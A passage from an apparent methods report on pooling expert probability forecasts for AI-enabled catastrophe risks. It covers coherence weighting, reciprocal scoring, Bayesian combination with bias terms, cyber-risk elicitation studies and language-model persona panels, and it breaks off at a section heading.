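Guanchun Wang and colleagues applied this idea to the 2008 US presidential election in *Aggregating Large Sets of Probabilistic Forecasts by Weighted Coherent Adjustment* (2011). They had nearly half a million forecasts from about 16,000 people, who estimated the chances of various results in individual states and of combinations of those results. The method looks for one coherent set of probabilities that is as close as possible to everyone's answers. If xᵢₖ is person i's probability for event k and wᵢ is her weight, it chooses the coherent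 probabilities pₖ that minimise

Σ wᵢ (xᵢₖ − pₖ)²

summed over all the people and the events they judged. People whose own answers are further from being coherent get a smaller wᵢ.

Christopher Karvetski and colleagues tested coherence weighting in *Probabilistic Coherence Weighting for Optimizing Expert Forecasts* (2013). They asked forecasters extra, logically related questions to expose contradictions, adjusted each person's answers to make them consistent, and gave more weight to forecasters who had contradicted themselves less. They report improvements of up to 30% over a simple average, but only part of that comes from the weights, since the adjustment alone can improve accuracy.

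Here is how the adjustment might work on an AI hazard panel. Suppose an expert puts next year's risk of an AI-assisted epidemic at 0.3%. In answer to separate questions, she says there is a 50% chance that next year's models will give reliable laboratory advice, and that the risk is 1.5% if they do and 0.1% if they don't. Those answers imply an overall risk of

0.5 × 1.5% + 0.5 × 0.1% = 0.8%

At least one of her four numbers must be wrong, but it's impossible to tell which from the arithmetic. Her answers would be coherent if the overall risk were 0.8%, if the chance of reliable advice were 14%, or if the risk with reliable advice were 0.5%.

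Minimising the squared changes gives an overall risk of 0.66%, but it cuts the risk without reliable advice from 0.1% to zero, which rules out something she only thought unlikely. Squared differences work well enough for elections, where most probabilities are far from zero, but they give almost no weight to a change from 0.1% to zero. Minimising the changes in log-odds avoids the zero and gives an overall risk of about 0.49%.

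The same problem affects the weights. Someone who gives an event a 50% chance and its opposite a 55% chance has made a fairly harmless mistake. Yet her squared error is about 70 times that of the expert above, whose two figures for the risk of an epidemic differ by a factor of nearly three. An analyst using coherence weights for rare events should therefore measure contradictions in log-odds too.

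Experts can pass the coherence test without being accurate. Someone who gives every kind of AI catastrophe a probability of zero is coherent. An expert can also calculate her overall estimate from her other answers, which makes them consistent but not necessarily right. On the illustrative panel, A and E could both be coherent even though their estimates differ by a factor of 1,000.

Weighting by coherence probably worked on the election forecasts partly because some of the 16,000 participants were careless, and careless people contradict themselves. A panel of a dozen specialists is likely to contain fewer such people. An expert who contradicts herself may even have considered more scenarios than one who chose a single number and scaled the rest to match.

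It seems better to show an expert her contradiction and ask which number she would change. In the example, she might realise that her 0.3% assumed next year's models would be no better than today's. If every expert corrects her contradictions before the analyst pools the answers, coherence weights have nothing left to penalise.

### Surprisingly popular answers

Sometimes a minority of a group knows the right answer and also knows that most people will get it wrong. Dražen Prelec, H. Sebastian Seung and John McCoy proposed a way to use this in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (2017). Each person answers a question and predicts how many others will give each answer. The analyst then picks the answer that is more popular than people predicted.

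Suppose 65% of a group say that Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, but the group's average prediction was that 75% would. "No" is more popular than predicted, at 35% instead of 25%, so the rule picks "no", which is correct because the capital is Harrisburg.

The rule works if people agree about how the group would vote in each possible case. Suppose everyone thinks that 90% of people would say yes if Philadelphia were the capital, and that 65% would say yes even if it weren't, because the city is well known. People who aren't certain of the answer will predict a yes vote between 65% and 90%. If 65% then say yes, the result is below the average prediction, which points to "no".

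Prelec and his co-authors tested the rule on state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions and the prices of artworks. It made about a fifth fewer errors than a majority vote. Some people know the answers to questions like these or have relevant training, but the minority may only have a different theory about the chance of an AI catastrophe.

The rule can also favour an answer because of who was recruited to the panel, rather than because its supporters know more. Suppose 30% of a panel say that an AI model has at least doubled the risk of an epidemic. The sceptics had expected 10% to say so and the others had expected 40%, so the average prediction was 19%. The rule picks "yes" because the actual share was higher than predicted. The minority may know something the sceptics don't, but the numbers would be the same if the organisers had recruited more worried experts than the sceptics realised.

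The problem is worse with small panels. Two of the five experts on the illustrative panel, or 40%, think the risk is at least 1%. Under the rule, the answer is "at least 1%" if the panel's average prediction for that share is 38%, but "below 1%" if the average is 42%. A single expert could reverse the answer by changing her prediction from 30% to 50%. The analyst can discourage this by paying experts for accurate predictions, which can be checked against the panel's actual votes, but an expert might care more about the answer than the payment.

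### Predicting another group's forecast

Reciprocal scoring also asks people to predict each other's answers, but it uses numerical forecasts and doesn't look for surprises. The organiser divides skilled forecasters into two groups that can't communicate, and rewards each person for accurately predicting the other group's median forecast. If everyone expects the others to work hard and report honestly, each person's best strategy is to do the same.

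Reciprocal scoring is attractive because it is fast, since nobody has to wait for the forecast events to happen. *The Forecasting Proficiency Test*, an essay by a participant in the forecasting project that identified the first superforecasters, estimates that it takes about 100 questions to reliably tell consistently accurate forecasters from lucky ones.

Karger and colleagues tested whether rewarding people for matching other forecasters' answers motivates them as well as rewarding them for accuracy does. In June 2021, they asked 1,284 people ten questions about the end of that month, on topics such as the number of COVID-19 cases, the weather and the price of oil. They randomly assigned the participants to three groups. One group could win prizes for accuracy, another for matching the forecasts of a panel of superforecasters, and the third by lottery. The superforecasters answered the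 questions separately.

| Group | People | Error of middle estimates | Error of all five percentiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prizes by lottery | 433 | −0.34 | −0.32 |
| Prizes for accuracy | 423 | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| Prizes for matching superforecasters | 428 | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| Superforecasters | 17 | −0.87 | −0.82 |

These are medians, in standard deviations from the lottery group's average, and lower is better. For middle estimates, reciprocal scoring did as well as rewarding accuracy. It did slightly worse on the full set of percentiles (p = 0.03), but this second measure is poor because it adds up the squared distances between each percentile and the true value, which rewards ranges that are too narrow.

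The experiment shows that reciprocal scoring can get people to make an effort on questions with plenty of data, but it didn't test whether forecasters with good reciprocal scores deserve more weight. The superforecasters whom the participants tried to match were also competing to be accurate about real events, which kept their answers close to the truth. On an AI hazard panel, both groups would be predicting each other, and no real outcomes would correct their errors.

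### When two groups make the same mistake

In a second study, Karger and colleagues used reciprocal scoring on questions that no outcome could settle. In August 2020, two teams of about a dozen proven forecasters predicted how many Americans would die of COVID-19 that year, and how many would die if the government immediately adopted each of several policies. The teams couldn't communicate, yet they ranked the policies very similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.83.

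Later research supports some of the ranking. The teams expected little benefit from banning gatherings of more than 50 people, and a study of 114 areas of Europe also found that restrictions on large gatherings were among the least effective measures. But the forecasters ranked a three-week stay-at-home order as the best single policy, and several later studies found only weak evidence for such orders. (The hypothetical order was stricter than many of the real ones.)

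The forecasts of total deaths could be checked, and they were too low. The median forecast for 2020 was 280,000, and the actual number was about 379,000. The median for 2021 was about 110,000, but nearly 317,000 people had died by the end of September. The teams had read many of the same models and news stories, so their agreement about policies was weaker evidence than two independent opinions would have been.

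Participants could also have won without doing careful work. Karger and colleagues imagine three forecasters who are asked how many people pandemics will kill in the next century and win a prize if their answers match. They could all say zero and win. One forecaster who always works hard is enough to prevent this, if the others know she is there and believe that careful work would lead everyone to the same answer. That last condition is doubtful for AI risk, because the estimates of AI experts and superforecasters still differed by a factor of eight after months of work in the 2022 tournament.

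Private information is another difficulty. If a forecaster uses a helpful article in an obscure language that the other team doesn't know about, her forecast will move further from their median. Karger and colleagues reply that large teams find most useful information. If each of 50 people has a 10% chance of finding the article, the chance that they all miss it is only 0.5%. But for AI hazards, the private information might be a company's confidential test results, which the other team has no chance of finding.

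Even public information can have too much influence. Karger and colleagues model a forecaster who cares about being right and about matching the others. If t and m measure how much she cares about each, her best forecast is

(t × her estimate of the truth + m × her prediction of the others' average) / (t + m)

In the model, each expert's only information is her own evidence. She therefore expects the average of the others' estimates to equal her own, and reports her estimate honestly.

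The result changes if everyone has read the same survey. Suppose the survey put a risk at 0.3%, a forecaster's own evidence points to 3%, and she considers the two equally reliable. Her honest estimate is their average on a logarithmic scale, 0.95%. If everyone cares as much about matching the others as about the truth, her best forecast falls to 0.65%. If everyone cares nine times as much about matching as about the truth, it falls to 0.37%. The survey's figure would then seem to have broad support, mostly because each forecaster expected the others to repeat it.

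In practice, the distortion may be modest. After the COVID-19 study, 12 of the 19 forecasters who completed an anonymous survey said they had always reported their true beliefs. The other seven said they sometimes hadn't, and estimated that their reports differed from their beliefs by about 15% on average. But the forecasters in this study had excelled in earlier forecasting exercises and probably cared about being right, so experts with a stake in an AI model's release might behave differently.

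Reciprocal scoring also needs a track record. Karger and colleagues rely on proven forecasters, so that each group has good reason to expect sensible answers from the other. No group has such a record on AI catastrophes. An organiser could still use the method to pay for effort and then weight everyone equally. Using the scores as weights would favour whoever was closest to the other group's median. If E were the only expert on the illustrative panel who was right, E would probably lose influence.

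### Equal weights as the default

Performance weights usually beat equal weights when good seed questions exist. Without seed questions, an analyst has to compare equal weights with substitutes for performance weights, and a bad substitute can be less accurate than equal weights.

Suppose five experts estimate a risk and their errors are independent. Four of them are typically wrong by a factor of ten, and the fifth by a factor of about three. The ideal weights would give the fifth expert half the total and divide the rest equally, but the analyst has to guess who the fifth expert is. Here is the average squared error of the pooled estimate, measured in orders of magnitude:

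| Weights | Squared error |
|---|---|
| Equal | 0.17 |
| Half to the best expert | 0.13 |
| Half to one of the others | 0.30 |

Picking the wrong expert does about three times as much harm as picking the best one does good, so the analyst should use unequal weights only if she can pick the best expert about three-quarters of the time. If she gives her chosen expert 30% of the weight instead of half, she needs to be right about 44% of the time. Reputation probably isn't a reliable enough guide to meet either threshold. If it correlates with accuracy as weakly as it did in the six workshops (0.18), the most highly regarded of five experts would be the most accurate only about one time in four.

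Cooke (2022), in *Supplementary Information for Structured Expert Judgment*, argues that any method that ignores performance implicitly assumes that differences between experts are just noise, an assumption his data strongly reject. I don't think equal weights require that assumption. An analyst can believe that one expert is much better than the others and still weight them equally because she doesn't know which one.

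The equally weighted linear pool failed the calibration test, scoring below 0.05, in only three of Cooke's 58 panels, the same number as with performance weights.

Equal weights also work much better with whole distributions than with best guesses. Cooke and colleagues found that, as a single estimate of a quantity, the median of an equally weighted pool of the experts' distributions was 46% better than the average of their medians. Weighting the pool by performance raised the improvement to 65%. So most of the gain came from asking experts how uncertain they were, which doesn't require seed questions.

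Cooke shows that across 49 panels, the simple average of experts' medians had an average error of about 1,472 times the true value, compared with 3.8 times for the median of the equally weighted pool. A few enormous errors account for most of that difference. Estimates of attacks per year or deaths per attack could easily contain such errors, so an analyst should ask experts for percentiles even if she only needs one number.

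Equal weights still leave the analyst to choose an average, and they don't correct a mistake that most of the panel shares.

An analyst can depart from equal weights for a specific reason. She might exclude someone who misread the question, or give two colleagues who built their estimates from the same model the combined weight of one expert. It would be sensible to write such rules down before seeing the estimates and to publish the equally weighted result as well.

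## Expert opinions treated as evidence

In the supra-Bayesian method, a decision maker treats experts' opinions as evidence and uses them to update her own prior. Unlike averaging the experts' estimates, this lets her account for what she already knows and for any suspicion that the whole panel errs in the same direction. To use the method, she must judge how likely each expert would be to give a certain estimate if the risk were high, and how likely if it were low. For AI hazards, she has little evidence on which to base those judgments.

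### What an opinion is worth

Suppose the yearly risk from an AI model is either 0.1% or 1%, and a regulator gives the higher figure a 20% chance. An expert tells her that the risk is 1%. She thinks he would say this 40% of the time if it were true, and 10% of the time if the risk were 0.1%. His answer therefore multiplies her odds on the higher figure by four, from 1:4 to 1:1, which is a 50% chance.

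The same answer from another expert could be weaker or stronger evidence. If he predicts disaster about everything and would have said 1% just as often in either case, she learns nothing from his answer. If he usually understates risks, and would have said 1% only 2% of the time when the risk was 0.1%, her probability rises to 83%.

In general, if x is the true value and x₁ to xₙ are the experts' estimates,

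p(x | x₁, …, xₙ) ∝ p(x) × p(x₁, …, xₙ | x)

The first factor on the right is the prior. The second is the likelihood, which is how probable these estimates would be if the true value were x.

Winkler's *The Consensus of Subjective Probability Distributions* (1968) considered a decision maker who knows little about a quantity and must combine several experts' distributions into one. Peter Morris set out the Bayesian framework in 1974. In *Combining Expert Judgments* (1977), he proved that a decision maker should multiply a calibrated expert's distribution by her own prior and rescale the result. If her prior is a bell curve on a logarithmic scale centred on 0.1%, and the expert's is equally wide and centred on 1%, the product is centred on about 0.3% and narrower than either.

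That extra confidence is justified only if the decision maker and the expert reached their views separately. *Calibration and the Aggregation of Probabilities* (1986) objected that Morris's later multiplicative rule gives the decision maker no way to allow for dependence between her assessment and the expert's. If both rely on the same study, multiplying their distributions counts that study twice.

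Ouchi (2004), in *A Literature Review on the Use of Expert Opinion*, describes a practical version by the engineers Ali Mosleh and George Apostolakis, in which each estimate is the true value plus an error. For probabilities, we can apply it to the logarithm of the odds:

xᵢ = x + bᵢ + eᵢ

Here bᵢ is expert i's bias, which is positive if she tends to overstate the risk, and eᵢ is a random error that follows a bell curve with standard deviation sᵢ. Suppose the prior is also a bell curve, with centre x₀ and standard deviation s₀, and the errors are independent. The posterior is then a bell curve with

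Variance: V = 1 / (1/s₀² + 1/s₁² + … + 1/sₙ²)

Centre: V × (x₀/s₀² + (x₁ − b₁)/s₁² + … + (xₙ − bₙ)/sₙ²)

The prior works like one more expert. An expert whose errors are typically half as large as another's gets four times the weight.

If the prior is too vague to matter and the experts are unbiased with equal errors, the centre of the posterior is the equally weighted logarithmic pool. *A Statistical Model for Combining Biased Expert Opinions* (Martz and Bryson, 1984) uses a similar model to show that the plain geometric mean is less accurate than an adjusted one unless the experts are unbiased and equally uncertain. An analyst gains this accuracy only if she makes the right adjustments.

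### How strongly plant components resist earthquakes

A fragility curve gives a component's chance of failing at each level of shaking. In 1980, Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory needed such curves to study earthquake risk at the Zion nuclear plant near Chicago, but manufacturers had rarely shaken components until they broke.

Livermore therefore sent questionnaires to 253 specialists in the nuclear industry, and 40 of them returned 120 questionnaires covering 31 kinds of component (George and Mensing, 1981, *Using Subjective Percentiles and Test Data for Estimating Fragility Functions*). The experts named the most likely ways for each component to fail and estimated the levels of shaking at which it would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of failing.

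According to Bohn, Dong and colleagues in *Development of Probabilistic Seismic Failure Relationships of Nuclear Components for the SSMRP*, the analysts weighted each answer by multiplying a score for the expert's background by a score for the source of the answer. Reactor vendors, engineering firms and component manufacturers scored 3, military experts 2 and everyone else 1. An answer based on test data scored 4, and one based only on opinion scored 1. A manufacturer's answer based on test data therefore had 12 times the weight of a professor's opinion.

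The analysts combined the survey with design calculations and shaking tests from a programme to protect missile sites. Their curve for a diesel generator gives a 50% chance of failure when peak shaking at the generator's location is 0.65g, and a 7% chance when it is 0.4g.

George and Mensing treated every percentile as an independent estimate, though they acknowledged that this was doubtful. An expert who overestimates a valve's median strength will probably overestimate its 10th percentile too. If the errors in her three percentiles are one error repeated, treating them as independent makes the standard error of the pooled strength too small by a factor of 1.7.

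*The Assessment of Probability Distributions from Expert Opinions* (Mosleh and Apostolakis, 1986) applies Bayes' rule to percentiles of this kind. Its likelihood represents how credible the analyst thinks the experts are. It allows for random error in each estimate, systematic bias, and links both among one expert's percentiles and between different experts. The paper uses the method to estimate fragility curves, compares it with the methods analysts used in practice, and varies its parameters to see how much each one matters.

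Expert bias can greatly change an estimated chance of failure. If the experts behind the diesel generator's curve had overstated its strength by 30%, its median strength would be 0.5g instead of 0.65g. With the same spread, its chance of failing at 0.4g would be 25% instead of 7%.

Livermore's weights could not correct such a bias and might have made it worse, because they favoured people who knew the equipment well, some of whom also had an interest in it looking strong. Lowering an expert's weight reduces her influence but does not correct her estimate. With a bias term, the analyst can adjust for the direction of her error and still use her knowledge. The same would apply to a developer's staff on a panel about the developer's own model.

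The engineers could also test more components. George and Mensing give a formula for updating the experts' curve with test results, in which each expert counts about as much as one tested component. Ten experts would outweigh four tests, but after a hundred tests the experts would have little influence. A panel on AI-enabled catastrophes can't expect to correct its estimates with outcomes in this way.

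### Applying the model to the illustrative panel

Suppose a regulator's prior for the yearly risk is centred on 0.1%, with a standard deviation of a factor of ten. She assumes that the five experts are unbiased and that their errors are independent and have the same typical size, close to the panel's actual spread. She is treating the risk as a fixed quantity, like the strength of a valve, that each expert measures imperfectly.

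With equal weights on the prior and the five experts, the centre in base-10 log-odds is

(−3.00 − 4.00 − 3.00 − 2.52 − 2.00 − 0.95) / 6 = −2.58

which corresponds to a median risk of 0.26%. The variance is 1/6, so the 90% range is about 0.06% to 1.2%. If she instead assumes that every expert overstates the odds tenfold, she subtracts 1 from each of the five estimates before averaging, and the median falls to about 0.04%.

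The mean of the posterior with no bias is 0.41%. It is above the median because high values raise the mean more than low values reduce it, as in Righetti's bioterrorism results. One standard deviation up is 0.67% and one down is 0.10%, and their average is already 0.39%.

The mean is the regulator's probability that a catastrophe will happen this year, because it averages over all the values the risk might have, so it is the figure to use for expected losses. If we again assume that a catastrophe would cost $1 trillion, the expected loss is $4.1 billion a year, and safeguards that would prevent it for $3 billion a year are worth buying. A regulator who used the median would estimate the loss at $2.6 billion and reject the safeguards.

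Both figures are below the 1% action level, but there is about an 8% chance that the true risk is above it. A regulator who required 95% confidence that the risk was below 1% would therefore insist on stronger safeguards.

### Choosing a prior

The prior has only a sixth of the weight in this example, so its centre doesn't matter much. Moving it from 0.1% to 0.01% lowers the posterior median to 0.18%, and moving it to 1% raises the median to 0.39%.

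The prior's width can matter much more. If the developer does the calculation with a prior centred on 0.01% and a standard deviation of only a factor of two, it would still put the median risk at 0.03% after hearing all five experts. A prior that gives no chance to risks above 1% is worse, since no evidence could change that. Lindley called the rule against such zero probabilities Cromwell's rule because Oliver Cromwell had advised the Church of Scotland to remember that it might be wrong (Baccelli and Stewart, 2023, *Support for Geometric Pooling*).

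The historical record is of little use in choosing a prior for AI catastrophes, because three years without one would be 73% likely even if expert E's estimate of 10% a year were right. Published surveys could also inform the prior, but if the panel's experts took part in those surveys or relied on them, using them counts the same opinions twice.

It would be sensible for the regulator, not the developer, to choose the prior and publish it before seeing the panel's estimates. She could also report the result with a very vague prior, so that readers could see how much her own prior affected the answer. Here that result is 0.32%, the same as the logarithmic pool gives.

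### Answers outside the experts' range

Without a bias correction, the model above can't give a median outside the range of the prior and the experts' estimates. That makes sense if the experts are making noisy estimates of the same quantity. But if each expert has separate evidence about whether a catastrophe will happen, the combined answer can be more extreme than any of their opinions, as in Mennen's example of two experts who both end up at 25%.

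Genest and Schervish (1985), in *Modeling Expert Judgments for Bayesian Updating*, derived a product formula for experts whose opinions are independent of one another once we know whether the event happens. In a simple version, every expert starts from the regulator's prior and updates correctly on private evidence. Dividing an expert's odds by the prior odds then shows how strong her evidence was, and the regulator can multiply the results:

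Posterior odds = prior odds × (odds₁ / prior odds) × … × (oddsₙ / prior odds)

With a prior of 0.1%, A's evidence divides the odds by 10, B's leaves them unchanged, and C's, D's and E's multiply them by 3, 10 and 111. Together they multiply the odds by about 336, which raises the yearly risk to 25%, even though no expert said more than 10%.

The difference is even larger if all five experts say 1%. The noisy-estimate model gives a median of about 0.7%, because the prior pulls it down. The product formula gives 99%, because it counts each opinion as a separate discovery that multiplies the odds by ten.

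That conclusion would be absurd if the panel's members had all read the same few papers. It could be right if they had different evidence, for example if one expert had seen a confidential model test and another had intelligence about a terrorist group. The regulator should therefore ask the experts what evidence they have and what they believed before seeing it, as well as what they conclude.

### When does a pool match Bayes' rule?

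Pools are much easier to use than a full Bayesian analysis, but they don't always give the same answer. Baccelli and Stewart study people who start from the same prior, receive true private information, update correctly and announce their new probabilities. Researchers had already shown that, in this setting, a linear pool with positive weights can't match the Bayesian answer except in trivial cases.

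To see why, suppose that averaging two experts' probabilities always gave the right answer. The regulator hears one expert say 10%. Since that expert has updated correctly, the regulator should now be at 10% too, and should expect to be at 10% on average after hearing from the other expert. But her final probability will be the average of the two opinions, so she must also expect the other opinion to be 10% on average.

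The same argument works in the other direction, so each expert's unadjusted opinion must be the best prediction of the other's. If the opinions sometimes differed, at least one of these predictions would have to be less extreme than the opinion it was based on. The linear pool can therefore be right every time only if the two experts never disagree.

Genest and Schervish justified a linear formula under different assumptions. Their decision maker specifies only what she expects the experts to say on average, not a full likelihood, and requires her updating formula to be consistent. The formula then combines her own prior with the experts' probabilities.

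Geometric pooling, also called logarithmic pooling, can match the Bayesian answer when private information rules out possibilities. Suppose an outbreak came from one of four laboratories, all equally likely at first. One investigator rules out laboratory 1, and another rules out laboratory 2.

| Laboratory | First investigator | Second investigator | Linear pool | Geometric pool | Bayes' rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
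| 1 | 0 | 1/3 | 1/6 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1/3 | 0 | 1/6 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 4 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

The linear pool still gives a third of the probability to laboratories that one of the investigators has ruled out. The geometric pool gives them none, which is a strength here because the investigators' zeros come from true information.

The match requires the investigators to announce their probabilities for all four laboratories. If they reported only the chance that it was laboratory 3, both would report 1/3 and either pool would give 1/3, although the right answer is 1/2.

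Baccelli and Stewart regard this result as an advantage of geometric pooling, and it is one under their assumptions. But experts on AI danger don't start from the same prior, can rarely rule anything out for certain, and often give a single probability. The result therefore only weakly supports using 0.32% instead of 2.28% for the illustrative panel.

### Guessing the experts' bias and error

With good seed questions, an analyst could estimate each expert's bias and typical error from her record. Without them, she has to guess. Sensitivity analysis, which repeats the calculation with different assumptions, shows how much each guess matters:

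| Change to the assumptions | Median risk | Mean risk |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.26% | 0.41% |
| Prior centred on 0.01% | 0.18% | 0.28% |
| Prior centred on 1% | 0.39% | 0.59% |
| Experts typically err by a factor of 100 | 0.19% | 0.59% |
| All experts overstate the odds tenfold | 0.04% | 0.06% |
| All experts understate the odds tenfold | 1.8% | 2.6% |

The assumed bias matters most because it shifts five of the six numbers in the average. If the regulator trusts the experts less, the median falls because the prior gets more weight, but the mean rises because the regulator remains more uncertain. The higher mean gives the regulator more reason to worry in this case.

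The analyst can also calculate how large an error in the experts' estimates would change the decision. The mean reaches the 1% action level if the experts understate the risk by a factor of about three. That seems entirely possible, but so does overstating the risk. Virologists overestimated how many novices would succeed in the 2025 laboratory trial, while most experts underestimated how soon AI would match the best virologists on the troubleshooting test.

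An analyst could use records of experts' errors in other fields, rather than a guess, to choose a plausible size for the errors on an AI panel. Shirazi (2009), in *Data-Informed Calibration and Aggregation of Expert Opinion in a Bayesian Framework*, built a general-purpose likelihood from such records in many subjects and reports that it can improve estimates. The likelihood is a less reliable guide to bias, which varies between fields. Studies that Shirazi cites found weather forecasters well calibrated, while financial analysts significantly overestimated the growth of company earnings.

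The analyst's own judgment may not be much better than the experts'. *Methods for the elicitation and use of expert opinion in risk assessment* reviewed five case studies from nuclear safety and found that most applications relied mainly on the common sense of the people involved, which was "not always an adequate guide".

The regulator could report a range instead of choosing one set of assumptions. *Opinion Pooling*, by Elkin and Pettigrew, discusses methods that do this for the experts' opinions, so that a group whose members say 20% and 40% has a joint opinion of 20% to 40%. For the illustrative panel, the means in the table run from 0.06% to 2.6%. This range accurately reflects what the regulator doesn't know, but it includes the action level, so she still has to decide which assumptions to act on.

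The range also depends on which assumptions the analyst thinks to vary. Every row in the table treats the experts as making noisy estimates of one quantity, and none comes close to the 25% that follows if they have separate evidence. Changing one assumption at a time can also miss the effects of combinations. If the prior is centred on 1% and the experts also understate the odds tenfold, the median rises to 2.6%. An analyst who wanted a particular verdict could leave out the combinations that contradict it, so she should publish the calculation in a form that lets others enter their own assumptions.

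## Cyber-risk panels and experts who share information

The Bayesian calculation for the illustrative panel assumed that the five experts' errors were independent, which is rarely true. Experts on AI-enabled cyber attacks read the same reports, study the same benchmarks and often work for the same few organisations, so they can all be wrong in the same direction. Some of the cyber-risk panels of 2025 and 2026 consisted of language models, which have even more in common than human experts do.

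### From benchmark scores to attack success

Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, asked cybersecurity experts to translate benchmark results into a risk. The researchers chose five puzzles from Cybench, a set of 40 from hacking competitions, with fastest human solving times ranging from 7 minutes to five and a half hours. For each puzzle, the experts assumed it was the hardest one a model could reliably solve and estimated the chance that a criminal group using that model would manage to create malware and deploy it against a large company. The researchers told them that the chance without a model was 25%, a figure from professional forecasters.

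Nine of the 20 invited experts attended the two-hour online workshop. Two left early and two others misunderstood the question, so the results for the three hardest puzzles come from only five people. The experts thought the models of early 2025 raised the chance of success to 30–35%, and that a model able to solve the hardest puzzles would raise it to 40–65%.

That last range combines estimates from two groups of experts who held separate discussions and disagreed. For the hardest puzzle, the final estimates were 70%, 70% and 75% in one group, and 38% and 38% in the other. The first group argued that many criminals have limited skills, so a model this capable would help them a lot. The second group thought the puzzles were a poor guide to real attacks, which are much messier. The average of the five estimates is 58%, more than 10 points from any expert's answer.

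Discussion may have caused part of the split. One member of the lower group wrote that the discussion had persuaded them to think less about how hard a puzzle was and more about whether it resembled a real network. But if the five experts had kept their views and joined the groups at random, the two lowest would still have ended up together one time in ten.

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* had a much broader scope, with nine models of different kinds of attack. The researchers approached 43 experts, and nine agreed to take part. The panel worked on only one of the nine models, which concerned ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized companies. Each expert had to estimate ten quantities at five levels of AI capability, making 50 sets of estimates, and then revise them after a discussion.

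The experts disagreed much more about quantities such as the number of attackers than about probabilities. Their disagreement about quantities also grew as the hypothetical AI became more capable. Part of the reason may be that a probability can't exceed 100%, whereas the number of attackers has no obvious limit.

### Panels made of language models

Participants in the workshop that Jackson and colleagues describe thought that useful estimates require knowledge of both AI and cybersecurity, but few people know both well. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* therefore proposes simulated experts, which are language models told to answer as a particular kind of specialist.

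For the other eight attack models, the cyber-risk researchers gave five such roles, called personas, to Claude Sonnet 4.5. They also ran the personas on the ransomware model to compare them with the human panel. The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the humans' on average, but their estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower. In some cases, the humans' estimates of the increase in total risk were more than ten times as large as the simulated experts'.

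The simulated experts also disagreed less with each other than the humans did, and the researchers acknowledge that the personas may have been too similar. A second round of estimates didn't noticeably improve the results, presumably because five copies of one model have little new information to exchange.

In two of the other eight models, the simulated estimates implied that current AI reduces the risk. The written explanations suggested that AI tools would hinder skilled attackers. But the personas also tended to give narrower and more symmetrical ranges than those for attacks without AI. This lowers the mean even if the middle estimate stays the same, as happened when Livermore's earthquake experts became less uncertain.

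Lorenz and Fritz (2026), in *Scalable Delphi*, tested panels of five personas on questions with known answers. They took three cybersecurity benchmarks with published scores for various AI agents, hid one score at a time, and asked the personas to predict it from the other scores and descriptions of the agents. The errors below are in percentage points:

| Benchmark | Correlation with true scores, GPT-5.1 | Correlation, Claude Opus 4.1 | Average error, GPT-5.1 | Average error, Opus 4.1 | Error from guessing the average score |
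|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BountyBench | 0.97 | 0.95 | 5.7 | 6.1 | 12.3 |
| Cybench | 0.97 | 0.98 | 4.5 | 4.9 | 20.0 |
| CyberGym | 0.91 | 0.93 | 5.6 | 4.9 | 16.7 |

The BountyBench correlations slightly overstate predictive skill, because agents score far higher at repairing software flaws than at finding them, and anyone who knows this can predict much of the variation. Within each type of task, the correlation was about 0.71.

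When Lorenz and Fritz hid the names of the agents and benchmarks, the correlations on Cybench and CyberGym became negative, so the models had been using what they knew about the agents, not just finding patterns in the numbers. The personas' uncertainty ranges contained the true score in only 39% to 80% of cases, depending on the benchmark.

The 73 hidden scores are a kind of seed question, and a human panel usually answers far fewer. But they only test whether a panel can predict benchmark scores from similar ones. A panel could do this well and still not know how many criminals would use a more capable model.

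Lorenz and Fritz also repeated both human studies. On the five Cybench puzzles, GPT-5.1's estimates differed from those of the human group with the higher estimates by an average of 5 percentage points, and Opus 4.1's by 12.8 points. The two human groups differed from each other by 16.6 points, so whether a simulated panel agrees with human experts depends partly on which group it is compared with.

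In the ransomware study, the simulated panels again matched the human experts more closely on probabilities than on quantities. The human experts' median estimate of the number of criminal groups making such attacks was 10 without AI and 30 with the most capable AI. With that AI, GPT-5.1's median was 27 and Opus 4.1's was 175. Sonnet 4.5 had tended to give lower quantities than the human experts, so a simulated panel's estimates can be higher or lower than the experts', depending on the model.

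Using models in place of experts is attractive because it is fast and cheap. Repeating the ransomware study took about 11 minutes per model and cost $11 with GPT-5.1 and $76 with Opus 4.1, whereas the human version took each expert weeks or months of occasional work.

### Why experts make the same mistakes

Human experts share many sources of error. Six of the nine named participants in Murray and colleagues' workshop came from three organisations, and at least three of the nine later co-wrote the larger cyber-risk study. The organisers put people from the same organisation in different groups, which stopped any one employer from dominating a discussion but couldn't make coworkers' errors independent.

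The participants also relied on the same background material. If the true chance of success without AI was 10% instead of 25%, everyone probably started too high. Everyone was also given the same puzzle descriptions, which the researchers had written with help from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Some experts pointed out that a puzzle can take a long time because it is tedious rather than difficult. Anyone who missed this would have overestimated the abilities of a model that solved such a puzzle.

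Simulated experts drawn from one model are the extreme case of shared information, because they have the same training as well as the same briefing. According to the ransomware study's worksheet, 30% of victims paid, and the average payment among them was $550,000. The researchers wanted to know how the average payment would change. With both GPT-5.1 and Opus 4.1, four of the five personas multiplied the two numbers and used about $165,000 as their baseline, while the human experts used $550,000.

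Feedback then made the mistake harder to see. The one Opus 4.1 persona that had read the question correctly cut its estimate from $575,000 to $275,000 after a summary described it as an outlier, though its GPT-5.1 counterpart did not move toward the group. Once Lorenz and Fritz reworded the question, every persona's first estimate was within 6% of $550,000. The example also shows that using a second model doesn't guarantee independent errors.

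An expert's errors can also be correlated across the steps of an attack. Jackson and colleagues note that most risk models assume the steps are independent, partly because the number of links to estimate grows quickly. Five parameters form 10 pairs, and ten parameters form 45.

Suppose one expert expects ten attacks a year, each with a 10% chance of success, and another expects one attack with a 1% chance. They expect 1 and 0.01 successful attacks a year, so their average is about 0.5. If an analyst averages each step before multiplying, she gets 5.5 attacks with a 5.5% chance of success, or about 0.3 successful attacks, because her method ignores that both high estimates came from the same expert. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* avoids this by taking all the values in each random sample from one expert.

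### The effective number of experts

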